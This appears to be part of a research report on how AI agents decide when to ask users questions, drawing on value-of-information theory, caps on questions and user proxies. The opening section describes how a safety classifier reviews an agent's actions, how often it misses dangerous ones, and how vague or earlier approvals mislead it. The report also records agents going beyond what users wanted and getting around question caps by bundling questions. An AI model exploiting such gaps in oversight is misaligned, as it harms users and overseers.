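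### Handing the check to a classifier

To reduce approval fatigue, Anthropic has a classifier review most actions in place of the user. Since 14 August 2026, this has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. As Anthropic described the system in March, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. A fast first stage errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about whether the user authorised it. When the classifier blocks something, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

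On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the classifier's two stages together blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If one action in a thousand were dangerous and the classifier caught 83% of those, as it did on real cases in March, about one in six blocked actions would be dangerous, compared with one in a thousand requests when an agent asks about every action. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would have far more reason to read them.

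The classifier caught 83% of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, but that figure comes from only 52 cases. Anthropic conceded that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. These users did have something to lose, but they had chosen which mode to use, perhaps according to how risky the task was, and flagged sessions are not typical.

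In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's announcement of the same name, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe and that the classifier is an improvement. But he objects that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, and he wants independent verification of Anthropic's results. He would rather limit what agents can reach, so that a wrong decision by a person or a classifier does less damage. Practitioners seem to want something similar. In the survey, 56% asked for finer control over what agents may access, and 58% wanted a lasting record of what agents had done.

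The classifier still depends on what people say. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it correctly flagged the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Sometimes the user had made a vague request that didn't cover the action, and sometimes they had approved something similar earlier in the session. If the developer clicks "yes" to a deletion at the fortieth prompt without reading it, the classifier may treat that click as a reason to allow the next deletion without asking him.

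## When is a question worth asking?

An agent deciding whether to ask or act has to weigh how much an answer would help against how much the question would tire the user.

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from hearing an answer before making it. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the idea in a 1961 book on decision theory, and Ronald Howard developed it in a 1966 paper. It is a difference between two expected values:

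value of information = expected value of the best choice after the answer − expected value of the best choice now

The system should ask if this is greater than the cost of the question, and otherwise act on what it knows.

### A worked example

Suppose the assistant estimates a 70% chance that the traveller wants the morning flight and a 30% chance that she wants the evening one. The right flight is worth 10 points to her and the wrong one is worth nothing. Booking the morning flight without asking yields 7 points on average. Asking yields 10 if she always answers correctly, so a perfect answer adds 3 points on average.

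Now suppose that 20% of her answers are wrong. In 100 cases, she would reply "evening" 38 times, 24 because she wants the evening flight and 14 by mistake. The assistant should still follow her reply, and it will be right 80% of the time. It can expect 8 points, so the answer adds 1 point.

At a 30% error rate, she would reply "evening" in 42 cases out of 100 and mean it in only 21 of them. An even chance gives the assistant no reason to switch flights, and neither would a reply of "morning". The question therefore doesn't help the assistant choose, although her reply would still carry about a tenth of a bit of information, by the reasoning about noisy answers earlier in the report. A system that asks whichever question it expects to learn the most from could waste questions this way.

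The answer's value falls by 0.1 points for each percentage point of error, reaching zero at 30%. If reading and answering the question takes effort worth 0.5 points to the traveller, the assistant should ask only if it expects an error rate below 25%.

Raising the stakes multiplies the value of an answer, so an answer worth nothing stays worth nothing. If the right flight were worth 100 points, an answer with 20% errors would add 10 points, and one with 30% errors would still add nothing. This changes if one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose the morning ticket is non-refundable, and booking it wrongly would subtract 30 points. Without asking, the assistant should now book the evening flight, for an expected 3 points, even though she probably wants the morning one. An answer with 30% errors would now add 1.3 points, because a reply of "morning" would make the morning ticket worth the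 risk.

Evaluating questions one at a time can also mislead. Suppose the assistant could ask two questions relevant to the choice of flight, such as when her first meeting starts and whether she minds getting up early. Each reply points to the wrong flight 30% of the time, independently of the other. Neither question adds anything alone, but if both replies point to the evening flight, she probably wants it. Asking both adds 0.84 points, but an assistant that checked only the next question would never ask either.

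### When each question makes later answers worse

The example uses a fixed error rate. If people answer less carefully as requests accumulate, each question also lowers the value of later ones. A simple model with invented numbers can show the consequences.

Suppose the assistant has to make many decisions like the choice of flight for the traveller in one day. It is 70% sure each time, and each right choice is worth 10 points. Her first answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that chance rises by two percentage points with each question she answers. We also subtract 0.5 points for the effort of answering each question.

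| Question | Error rate | Value of information | After subtracting her effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 4th | 16% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 8th | 24% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 9th | 26% | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 11th | 30% | 0 | −0.5 |

The assistant should stop after eight questions. If her error rate stayed at 10%, every question would be worth asking.

When all the decisions matter equally, the assistant can find this stopping point by checking each question on its own merits. It can't do so if a more important decision is still to come. Suppose the last decision of the day is worth 200 points, and the assistant is again 70% sure. Each earlier question adds two percentage points to the error rate of that last answer, which costs 200 × 0.02 = 4 points. An ordinary question gains at most 1.5. The rule for a tiring user is therefore to ask only if

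value of information > effort of answering + expected harm to later answers

and no ordinary question passes this test before the important one.

| Plan | Gain from ordinary questions | Gain from the important question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary questions, then the important one | 6.4 | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| Only the important question | 0 | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| The important question, then seven ordinary ones | 4.9 | 39.5 | 44.4 |

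If the assistant can choose the order, it should ask the important question first. Often it can't, because it doesn't know whether an important decision will come up. If the chance is one in ten, the expected harm is 0.4 points per question, and the assistant should stop after six ordinary questions instead of eight to save some of the user's attention for that possible decision.

All this assumes that the assistant knows how the error rate rises. If it kept believing that 90% of her answers were right and followed every reply, from the twelfth question onwards it would make worse choices than if it had not asked. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* proves that information never lowers the expected reward of a system that makes the best use of it. But the proof requires the system to predict replies with the right probabilities, which it would not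 do if it failed to notice that the user had stopped reading.

Real error rates may not rise in a straight line, and they may fall again after a break. In some of the survey experiments they hardly rose at all. When that is the case, the harm to later answers disappears and the ordinary rule is enough.

### Having a language model estimate the value

The example started from a known probability of 70%, but a real assistant has to estimate it. Dong and colleagues use a language model for this. At every turn, their method goes through these steps:

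1. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. The system works out the expected value of the best action under those probabilities.
3. The model proposes a few questions with a fixed set of possible replies.
4. For each question, the model predicts how likely each reply is and re-estimates the probabilities as if it had heard that reply. The system then works out the best action in each case.
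5. The system averages over the replies, then subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of the question. If any question comes out above zero, it asks the best one. Otherwise it acts.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In two guessing games, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1, or one of 15 diseases for a reward of 10. In the third task, it was given a user's last five flight choices and predicted which of three new flights they would prefer. In the fourth, it shopped online with an incomplete request, such as "buy a t-shirt". They compared the method with alternatives that included asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

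The researchers report that the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives separately for each condition. In the flight task, GPT-4.1 asked 1.5 questions on average and did as well as when it always asked four.

The value-of-information method also responded to stakes. In one animal game, it stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed "alpaca" with only 55% confidence, because another question was no longer worth asking. A rule that required 90% confidence would have continued until question 17. In a medical case, the confidence rule stopped after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis, while the value-of-information method kept asking and revised it.

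The method's two clear losses came in the guessing games when the penalty for asking questions was high. At the highest penalty, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. With accurate estimates, the method would have done no worse than the silent agent, so it must have overestimated what its questions would achieve. It also lost narrowly in some other cases, which suggests that the count of 18 treats near-ties as matches.

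Dong and colleagues call the method parameter-free because it has no threshold to tune, but somebody still has to choose a penalty for each question, in the same units as the reward. They use a fixed penalty, such as 0.01 or 0.05, so the twentieth question carries the same penalty as the first. They acknowledge that this is a simplification and say the rule would work with a more realistic penalty. A developer could account for fatigue by raising the error rate of the predicted replies in step 4 and counting the harm to later answers in step 5.

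### Capping the number of questions

Developers who do not trust such estimates can limit the number of questions instead. Zhang and colleagues tested caps of one, two and three discretionary questions per task. Eight language models acted as customer-service agents for a shop, an airline and a phone company, and as assistants in an online shopping task. Simulated users started with a vague request and gave details only when asked. Without a cap, the models asked an average of 2.84 questions per session.

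The researchers also wanted to measure how demanding the questions were. Their user-attention cost charges one unit for each question, up to one more if it is hard to read, and up to one more if it is not worth asking:

user-attention cost = sum over questions of [1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)]

An AI judge scores each question's readability, r, from 0 to 20 and its value, v, from 0 to 10. A question gets a high value only if the task needs the answer, the user can supply it, the conversation does not already contain it, and the agent cannot look it up. For example, a question with a readability of 16 and a value of 8 carries a penalty of 1.4 units. If the user had already answered it, its value would be 0 and the penalty would rise to 2.2 units.

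| Cap | Attention cost saved | Task reward, out of 100 | Share of total reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 100% | 35.4 | 72% | 0% |
| One | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
| Two | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| Three | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| No cap | 0% | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |

The last column is a better measure of what is lost under the caps. With a cap of one question, agents kept 86% of the reward, but agents that asked nothing already earned 72%, so the cap removed half of the gain from asking.

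Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much users value their attention. The questions that a cap of three prevented had added only 1.8 reward points per unit of attention, about half the average. The cap is better only for users who would give up more than about two points to save one unit.

The savings also depend on which requests count. Sessions averaged about 3.7 exempt requests (logins and required confirmations), more than the number of discretionary questions. If each exempt request also counts as one unit, the savings fall from 73%, 52% and 36% to 38%, 27% and 17%. The savings for the person answering may be closer to those lower figures.

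Agents partly got around the caps by putting several questions in one message, which counted only once. With a cap of one, 64% of messages contained more than one question, compared with 53% without a cap. The number of individual questions still fell by 68%. In the shopping task, a single message kept 93% of the gain from asking, because the user could list a size, a colour and a price limit in one reply. In the other three settings, it kept only 20% to 35%. A developer would therefore need different caps for different tasks.

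Models differed even more than tasks. In the phone company's sessions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When the researchers valued a unit of attention at three reward points, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions and the other five with one. A model that asks good questions should therefore be allowed to ask more of them.

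### Does the attention cost match what people find tiring?

The annotators from the first section, who found pointless questions more tiring than long ones, compared 120 pairs of conversations. In the 60 pairs with equal numbers of questions, the total attention the questions took predicted the annotators' choice about as well as the value of the questions alone (75% vs. 74% of the time).

In the other 60 pairs, one conversation had more questions. The annotators rated its questions more of a burden in 91% of their answers, but rated the conversation as a whole more tiring in only 62.5%. The number of questions alone is apparently a weak guide to how tiring a conversation seems.

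These ratings probably make the measure look better than it is. The researchers chose pairs with the same number of questions but a clear gap in attention cost. Most of that gap came from the value of the questions, so the test could reveal little about readability.

### Why a value-of-information gate failed

Zhang and colleagues also adapted Dong and colleagues' method into a gate meant to stop questions not worth asking. The gate did not reduce the attention cost, which was 30.7 on a 100-point scale with the gate and 29.5 without any limits. Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced it to 24.9, and the caps reduced it to 13.7 on average.

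Part of the explanation is that the gate estimated how much a question would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation, rather than how much it would raise the reward. The two are equivalent in the flight example, where a rise from 70% to 80% is worth 1 point. But they differ if two interpretations call for the same action. Learning whether the traveller is going to a conference or a trade fair could settle the assistant's uncertainty without changing which flight it should book. They also differ when some mistakes are more serious than others.

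The gate was also lenient. It let a question through if the estimated rise in probability was more than about 27 percentage points, and 82% of the estimates the researchers examined were higher than that. In the three customer-service settings, if the gate still rejected a question after two revisions, the system sent it to the user anyway. Confirmations and suggestions did not go through the gate.

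The researchers then fixed the enforcement and tried two stricter thresholds on three GPT models. The number of questions fell from 3.4 per session to 1.7 and 0.4, so the gate could now control how often agents asked. But agents with simple caps earned 4.2 and 3.0 more reward points for the same demand on attention. When the researchers combined the original threshold with a cap, agents asked as many questions as with the cap alone but earned 4.6 fewer points for the same demand on attention. The gate had replaced some of the agents' questions with worse ones. Its estimates for the questions it approved did not correlate with the judge's scores.

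This is evidence against the estimates rather than against the rule. In Dong and colleagues' guessing games, the agent had a complete list of possible answers and the value of a correct one. In customer service, the model had to generate up to five interpretations itself, and the right one may not have been among them, in which case the calculated value would be wrong even if the arithmetic was correct.

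The two studies also conflict less than they seem to. Both adapted the same online shopping task, and Dong and colleagues' own method had almost no advantage on it. With GPT-4.1, it tied with the best alternative at the lower question cost. At the higher cost, it scored 0.52, compared with 0.54 for asking nothing. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results apply to their version of the method, not to the original in its original setting.

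For now, a developer should probably rely on a cap for ordinary questions, because a cap works even when estimates of a question's value are wrong. But it would also block a fourth question whose answer could prevent a disaster, so the assistant should count questions about expensive or irreversible actions but never suppress them. Estimates of value could still help the assistant decide which questions to ask first.

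The agent also needs something sensible to do when it reaches the cap. Zhang and colleagues' system instructed it to continue with reasonable defaults. With a cap of one question, the three GPT models sometimes kept asking anyway, and in about 6% of customer-service sessions the system had to send a stock message saying it could not make further progress.

### Checking questions against what the user has already said

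A cap limits how many questions an agent asks but doesn't improve them. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a memory-guided review. Before a question reaches the user, the same language model checks it against a record containing the user's replies word for word, a summary of the task, and links to the evidence for each entry. The model then approves the question, replaces it with a better one, or blocks it because the agent already has the answer or can look it up.

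At the same cap, the review reduced attention cost by another 13% and lowered the reward by less than one point. It removed 20% of the questions that the judge had scored 4 out of 10 or lower, but only 5% of those scored 8 or higher. It added about eight seconds of computing time to each session.

Without the memory, the review removed good and bad questions alike, and agents earned slightly less reward at equal cost than with no review. When GPT-6-Astra asked phone customers for their line number without the memory, 36% of its questions were repeats. That fell to 18% when the reviewer could see more of the recent conversation, and to 1% with the permanent record. In most of the repeats, the customer had already given the number.

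A reviewer can also block questions that the agent should have asked. In the shopping task, the reviewer mistook the options on a product page for the shopper's preferences. If a page listed several waist sizes, it treated the size as known, although the shopper had not chosen one. About 95% of the questions it blocked there concerned something the shopper had not told the agent. When the researchers required a specific reason for each block, the reward rose by 5.2 points in tests with three models. The change seemed harmful in the retail setting during development, so they did not apply it there.

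That failure points to a larger problem with scoring only the questions agents ask. Each shopper had about seven requirements that the opening request left out, and even without a cap, agents learned only 31% of them. They asked too few useful questions as well as too many useless ones, and a cap can correct only the excess. The judge may also have overestimated the review's benefit. A judge from another developer, which agreed with human annotators less often, found a much smaller improvement in question quality that could have been zero.

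### Acting first and letting the user correct

Sometimes the easiest way to learn what someone wants is to guess and see whether they object. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, from September 2026, describes a method, REVOIR, that compares the value of asking with the value of acting, and counts what the system would learn from a correction as part of the value of acting.

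The researchers tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions with a small Llama model. When the system had only one chance to answer, REVOIR asked up to 5.6 questions, depending on how many words the simulated user was willing to read and write. When the user could correct a wrong answer, the highest total of questions and corrections was 4.1. Rival methods' totals rose when corrections were possible, because they kept asking as before and then received corrections too. REVOIR's total did not fall under the tightest word limit, where it asked few questions to begin with.

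In a second test, REVOIR planned household tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did better than a system that always asked. The researchers had set the penalty for asking a question close to zero, so REVOIR must have stopped mainly because it estimated that further answers would add almost nothing.

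Relying on corrections makes sense only when mistakes are reversible and people notice them. A traveller can reject a suggested itinerary, but correcting a non-refundable booking is expensive. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who had answered clarifying questions accepted about half of the recommendations that broke one of their own requirements. An assistant that took the lack of a correction as approval would have learned the wrong preferences.

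REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it could miss pairs of questions that are useful only together. In the factual task, it penalizes only words above a per-message limit, so short questions add no penalty no matter how many have come before.

### Training a model to ask useful questions

Li and colleagues build the value of questions into training, so the model does not have to calculate it during a conversation. Their method, CIGAsk, gives the reward mentioned in the first section, which depends on how much the user's reply helps. A fixed copy of the model supplies the probabilities:

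reward for a question = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

Counterfactual information gain, unlike the value of information, measures what a reply actually contributed. Calculating it requires the correct answer, so it is available only in training, where it teaches the model to ask specific questions. In one example, a user asked for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that covered two years. A model without this training asked for "more context", learned nothing and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and gave the right one.

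A separate bonus teaches the model when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one. On a set of questions about financial tables, the trained model asked about 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. Without the bonus, those shares were 17% and 4%.

Asking unnecessary questions on 26% of clear requests is a serious problem when most requests are clear, and only about 16% of the requests in that dataset were ambiguous. In every 100 requests, the model would ask questions on about 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones, so about six in ten of its interruptions would be unnecessary. Hospital alarms have the same base-rate problem. The bonus also doesn't depend on the number of questions, so a second unnecessary question about the same request adds no penalty, although training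 allows no more than three. As with REVOIR, the replies came from simulated users, who in this case knew exactly what they wanted and cooperated.

### Users with unusual preferences

A rule that maximises the average benefit can serve some people badly. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) model this mathematically in *When to Ask a Question*. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, such as travellers who like museums and travellers who like restaurants, but each person has some probability of differing from their group on any given item. The system can ask about individual items and has to guess the rest. The basic version of the model penalises a question as much as a wrong guess.

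Suppose there are ten items, the groups are equally large and people depart from their group's taste on 10% of items. A system that asks nothing can expect to get five items right. Asking one question raises the expected score to about 7.4, after subtracting the penalty for asking, because the reply usually reveals the person's group. If people depart from their group's taste on 40% of items, asking one question lowers the expected score to about 4.7, because even a truthful answer about one item is weak evidence of the person's other tastes.

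Asking nothing is also best on average when one group is much larger. If 90% of users belong to the majority and people differ from their group's taste on 10% of items, the system scores an average of 8.2 by guessing that everyone shares the majority's tastes. Asking one question would reduce that to 7.4. Without asking, though, the system gets about nine items out of ten right for members of the majority and only about one out of ten for members of the minority.

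Park and colleagues then used the rankings that 5,000 people had given to ten kinds of sushi. When each question counted as 0.3 of a wrong guess, asking four questions gave the best average result. As they gave more weight to the people the system served worst, the best number rose to nine and then to all ten. One or two questions brought no gain on average, so a system that checked only whether the next question was worth asking would probably have asked none.

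The model assumes that everyone finds a question equally burdensome and answers it correctly. If people with unusual tastes have to answer more questions before the system learns their preferences, they may also be the first to tire. A fair cap might therefore allow more questions when the early answers do not fit a common pattern.

### The users in these studies do not tire

All of these studies assume that being asked a question leaves the user just as able and willing to answer the next one. Dong and colleagues use a fixed penalty for each question, Park and colleagues use the same penalty for every user, and REVOIR bases the penalty on the number of words. Zhang and colleagues use an AI judge and check it against people's impressions of transcripts. None of them set the penalty by measuring how a question affects a real person's later answers.

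REVOIR tested simulated users who dismissed up to 90% of questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." The method still worked well, but a system can recognise and ignore such replies. The test did not include careless "yes" answers, which are harder to spot.

The value of asking also depends on how forthcoming the simulated users are. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the memory-guided review raised GPT-6-Astra's reward by 11.7 points when users disclosed only what the model asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed their original instructions. The researchers do not know which version is closer to how real users behave.

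The missing measurement could greatly change the advice. In the model of the tiring traveller, the assistant should stop after eight questions if each one adds two percentage points to her error rate, but after 75 if each adds only a fifth of a point. The evidence in earlier sections doesn't show which figure is closer. The workers who compared imaginary presidential candidates hardly got worse over 30 choices, while the decline among Anthropic's testers works out at roughly a quarter of a point per prompt or less, even if the prompts caused all of it.

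A developer could measure the effect by randomly varying how many minor questions the system asks before one whose answer the developer can check, such as a date already in the user's calendar. The measured rise in errors per extra question would replace the invented two points in the model. That rise would probably differ between people and tasks, and between questions that need only a click on "approve" and questions that take some thought.

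## Can a system learn as much while asking less?

Nobody knows how quickly questions wear people out, so it is safest to design systems that need fewer of them. Besides capping its questions and remembering earlier answers, a system can get more out of each answer, learn from what people do anyway, have a language model answer in their place, or use what it has learned from other people. The last four methods reduce the number of questions but introduce errors that asking directly would have avoided.

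### One sentence instead of many comparisons

A preference comparison supplies at most one bit of information, but a sentence can supply several. Suppose the assistant is choosing among eight airlines and four times of day, and every combination is equally likely to be the traveller's favourite. If she names an airline and says "in the evening", she has picked one combination out of 32, which gives as much information as five yes-or-no answers that each halve the remaining options. She can also add an exception, such as "unless it costs £100 more", that might take many comparisons to find.

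*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) tested this with ten adults who had partial or complete paralysis. Participants watched videos of a robot fetching objects in a kitchen, then gave their preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it should announce what it was doing. Each participant used three methods, in an order that varied.

| Method | What participants did | Average result |
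|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chose a level for each setting in seven situations | Finished in 4 min 10 s |
| Comparisons | Chose between two ways the robot could behave | 41 of 153 comparisons in 30 minutes |
| Own words | Commented by speech or text on each phase of the task | Finished in 6 min 16 s, with 73 words |

The researchers stopped the comparisons after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. At the participants' pace, all 153 would have taken nearly two hours. Participants rated commenting in their own words as less demanding than the comparisons on every scale of a standard workload questionnaire. The results were closer for the multiple-choice questionnaire, which took less time than commenting but which participants found more demanding mentally and physically. They rated it slightly better than commenting for effort and frustration, but that difference came from one person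 who had done the comparisons just before commenting and was still exhausted.

Comparing every pair is inefficient. A set of 18 options has 153 pairs, and if that is where the number comes from, 17 comparisons would be enough to find a favourite by comparing each winner with the next option. That would still have taken about 12 minutes. This method also works only if preferences are consistent, and the researchers wanted to allow for people who like a fast robot and a silent robot but would be startled by one that is both.

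To turn comments into behaviour, a language model sorted them into categories from occupational therapy, inferred a default for each setting along with any exceptions, and wrote these as yes-or-no rules. Two experts checked all 42 inferred preferences and found that the rules included every one. Participants mostly considered the rules appropriate, and three occupational therapists judged them safe and faithful to what people had said. The study shows that commenting is much easier than making comparisons, but it does not show that commenting is equally accurate, since it did not compare these rules with rules from the other two methods.

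The model may introduce new errors by misreading a comment or filling in what the person left out. One participant gave only four words of feedback, so most of that person's rules must have come from the model. Someone who reads the finished rules may not notice which parts the model guessed.

Having a language model ask open questions goes back to *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). In the published version, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) had 388 people spend five minutes conveying their preferences or judgments about news articles, the ethics of stealing bread, or what counts as a valid email address. Some answered questions from GPT-4, while others wrote a description or labelled examples. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new cases, and methods scored higher if they reached good predictions quickly.

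Open questions did better than written descriptions for articles and email addresses, and about as well for moral judgments. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and sometimes less demanding. For articles, open questions also did better than labelled examples, including those chosen by an active learning method. The other two tasks did not include that comparison, and each combination of task and method had only 20 to 30 participants.

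In a later Google study, *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained a model to ask general questions before specific ones. They took complete profiles of film tastes and removed details one at a time, starting with the most specific. The model learned to ask for those details in reverse order, so it asks about genres before directors. That order makes sense for people who may leave early, but the researchers tested it only on simulated users, who don't leave early.

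Open answers also take longer than clicks, as Allu and Kagan's event searches showed. One open question followed by a few clickable ones may therefore work better than a series of open questions.

### Learning from what people do anyway

People also reveal preferences when they edit a draft, correct a mistake or choose between options, and a system can learn from these actions without asking more questions. Li and colleagues cite an analysis in which up to 30% of chatbot conversations contained explicit feedback. In about 35% of those cases, the user had rephrased a request, presumably because the system had misunderstood it.

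*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train on such replies. In its example, a user asks for a "yes" or "no" on whether water is wet, and complains when the model adds "water is wet" to its "yes". The method calculates how much the complaint would have changed the probability of each word in the original answer:

signal for a word = log P(word, given the user's reply) − log P(word, without it)

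Training discourages the superfluous words because they become less likely once the model takes the complaint into account, and it reinforces words that become more likely.

Researchers disagree about how well this kind of feedback works. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, extracted it from two large collections of conversations. Training on the content of the feedback improved performance on short, human-designed test questions, but not on longer and more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluations. In their experiments, models with access to feedback fixed the problem significantly more often than models without it, but AI judges frequently preferred the unfixed answers. That could explain some of the disappointing results, but it doesn't obviously explain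 why performance improved on short questions and not on long ones.

Past choices are harder to interpret than complaints, because they depend on what was available. The traveller may have taken a 6 a.m. flight because the later ones were full, or because her employer was paying. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) gave a language model only a decision maker's choices and asked it for recommendations in new situations. The model reliably learned some kinds of preferences but persistently failed to learn others.

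Silence is even weaker evidence. A traveller who doesn't object to an itinerary may like it, but she may also have missed a mistake, fixed it herself or given up on the assistant. Even explicit acceptance is weak evidence that a recommendation is correct. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who had answered clarifying questions accepted 76% of correct recommendations and 52% of faulty ones, so an acceptance multiplies the odds that a recommendation was correct by only about 1.5.

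A system that treats acceptance as approval can also confirm its own mistakes. If the traveller accepts two morning flights and the assistant stops showing her evening ones, she will accept more morning flights, and her record will show a strong preference that she may not have. The assistant could prevent this by occasionally including an evening flight, which gives her one more option to read but no extra question to answer.

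### A model that answers for the person

At some business schools, students score courses and pairs of courses on a form, and software uses the scores to assign schedules. Students often make mistakes on the form, so an earlier system then had them compare possible schedules. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced those comparisons with a single written description from each student. A language model used the description to make about 300 comparisons on the student's behalf.

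The resulting schedules were worth 19.3% more to students than those based on the form alone. In the same simulation, having students answer 20 comparisons themselves added 14.2%. The proxy's answers were right about 72% of the time, so by the formula for noisy answers, each was worth at most 0.14 bits. If their errors were independent, 300 of them could carry as much information as 43 perfect answers, so the proxy could plausibly beat 20 good ones.

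However, the students were simulated. Another language model wrote their descriptions from complete lists of their preferences, and every course had unlimited places. A real student might forget to mention that two courses cover the same material. Whether the proxy answered 300 comparisons or 3,000, it could only guess at what she left out, based on what people generally want.

Tests on real people suggest that models predict what people in general want much better than they predict individuals. A digital twin is a model given extensive information about one person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that twins built from interviews reached 83% to 86% accuracy on a social survey, relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. But models given only people's demographics reached 74%.

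Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, with 19 new studies and 164 outcomes. Their twins had each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. In the table, accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the model's, measured as a share of the answer scale. The correlation shows how well the model predicted which people would give higher or lower answers than others.

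| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

People spent nearly two and a half hours giving the 500 answers, which added almost nothing to accuracy beyond the demographic facts. The answers improved the correlation, but it was still weak. The twins' answers also varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. A twin saves questions only if someone has already collected the answers, and even then it may mostly describe a typical person of the same age, education and politics.

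In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked Americans which of two life stories they would prefer for themselves, and gave GPT-5.4 the same choices. Pairs of people chose the same story 61% of the time. The model chose the same story as a person about 66% to 68% of the time, so its choice predicted a stranger's choice better than another person's did.

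The study's estimates also imply how much a personal proxy could add. On average, 80% of people truly preferred the more popular story, and people chose as if at random about 30% of the time. A model that always predicted the majority's preference would therefore match a person's stated choice about 71% of the time, and one that always predicted the individual's true preference would match it about 85% of the time. GPT-5.4's accuracy is already close to the first figure, but its predictions hardly improved when the researchers gave it information about people's demographics and attitudes.

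A proxy can also reproduce averages closely without predicting individuals. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, compared people with their digital twins in 12 behavioural experiments. In one, reframing a question had a similar effect on both, but whether a person answered unusually high or low had almost no relation to how their twin answered. Across the experiments, twins could not replace even the last 10% of human answers without a loss of precision. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) makes the same point about personality questionnaires, where a low average error does not show that a model has captured the individual.

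### When nobody checks the proxy

Soumalias and colleagues also simulated proxies of different accuracy, with a value of 100 representing the schedule from the form alone.

| Share of proxy answers that were right | Value of the schedule | Students who did better than with the form |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 126.5 | 84.5% |
| 65% | 118.0 | 71.9% |
| 60% | 104.3 | 52.9% |
| 55% | 85.8 | 26.1% |

At 55%, the proxy was still right more often than not, but it left about three-quarters of students worse off. Errors can compound in two ways. The system uses earlier answers to choose later comparisons, so a wrong answer can lead it to compare the wrong schedules. It then assigns the schedule with the highest predicted value, which is likely to be one it has overrated.

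The researchers assumed in their simulation that errors were independent, which is probably too optimistic. A model that misreads one sentence of a description will make the same mistake in every comparison that depends on it. The researchers justify the assumption by noting that accuracy stayed about constant over the process, but errors can occur at a constant rate and still come from the same misunderstanding. The actual language model, at about 72% accuracy, produced less valuable schedules (119.3) than the simulated proxy did at 70%. Dependent errors would explain this, although the uncertainty ranges barely overlap.

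Suppose a proxy misreads the traveller's "I like to get in early" as a wish for morning flights, when she meant arriving the day before, and so picks the morning flight in ten comparisons. If the assistant treats these as ten independent answers with 72% accuracy, each multiplies the odds that she prefers morning flights by 0.72/0.28, or 2.6, and all ten multiply them by about 12,600. But all ten answers come from the same misreading, so the odds should rise by a factor of only 2.6.

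She could check the proxy by answering some of the comparisons herself. But she would need to answer about 50 to tell a proxy that is right 72% of the time from one that is right 55% of the time, which is more than the 20 questions the proxy was supposed to save. Even then, she would have a 5% risk of passing the bad proxy and a 20% risk of failing the good one. A developer can spread the checks over many users, but that measures the proxies' average accuracy without showing which users have a bad one. Wang and colleagues found the same limit in a study of political attitudes. With 500 human answers, they reduced GPT-5.4's average error from 26.5 to 3.7 points, but such corrections cannot supply missing information about individuals.

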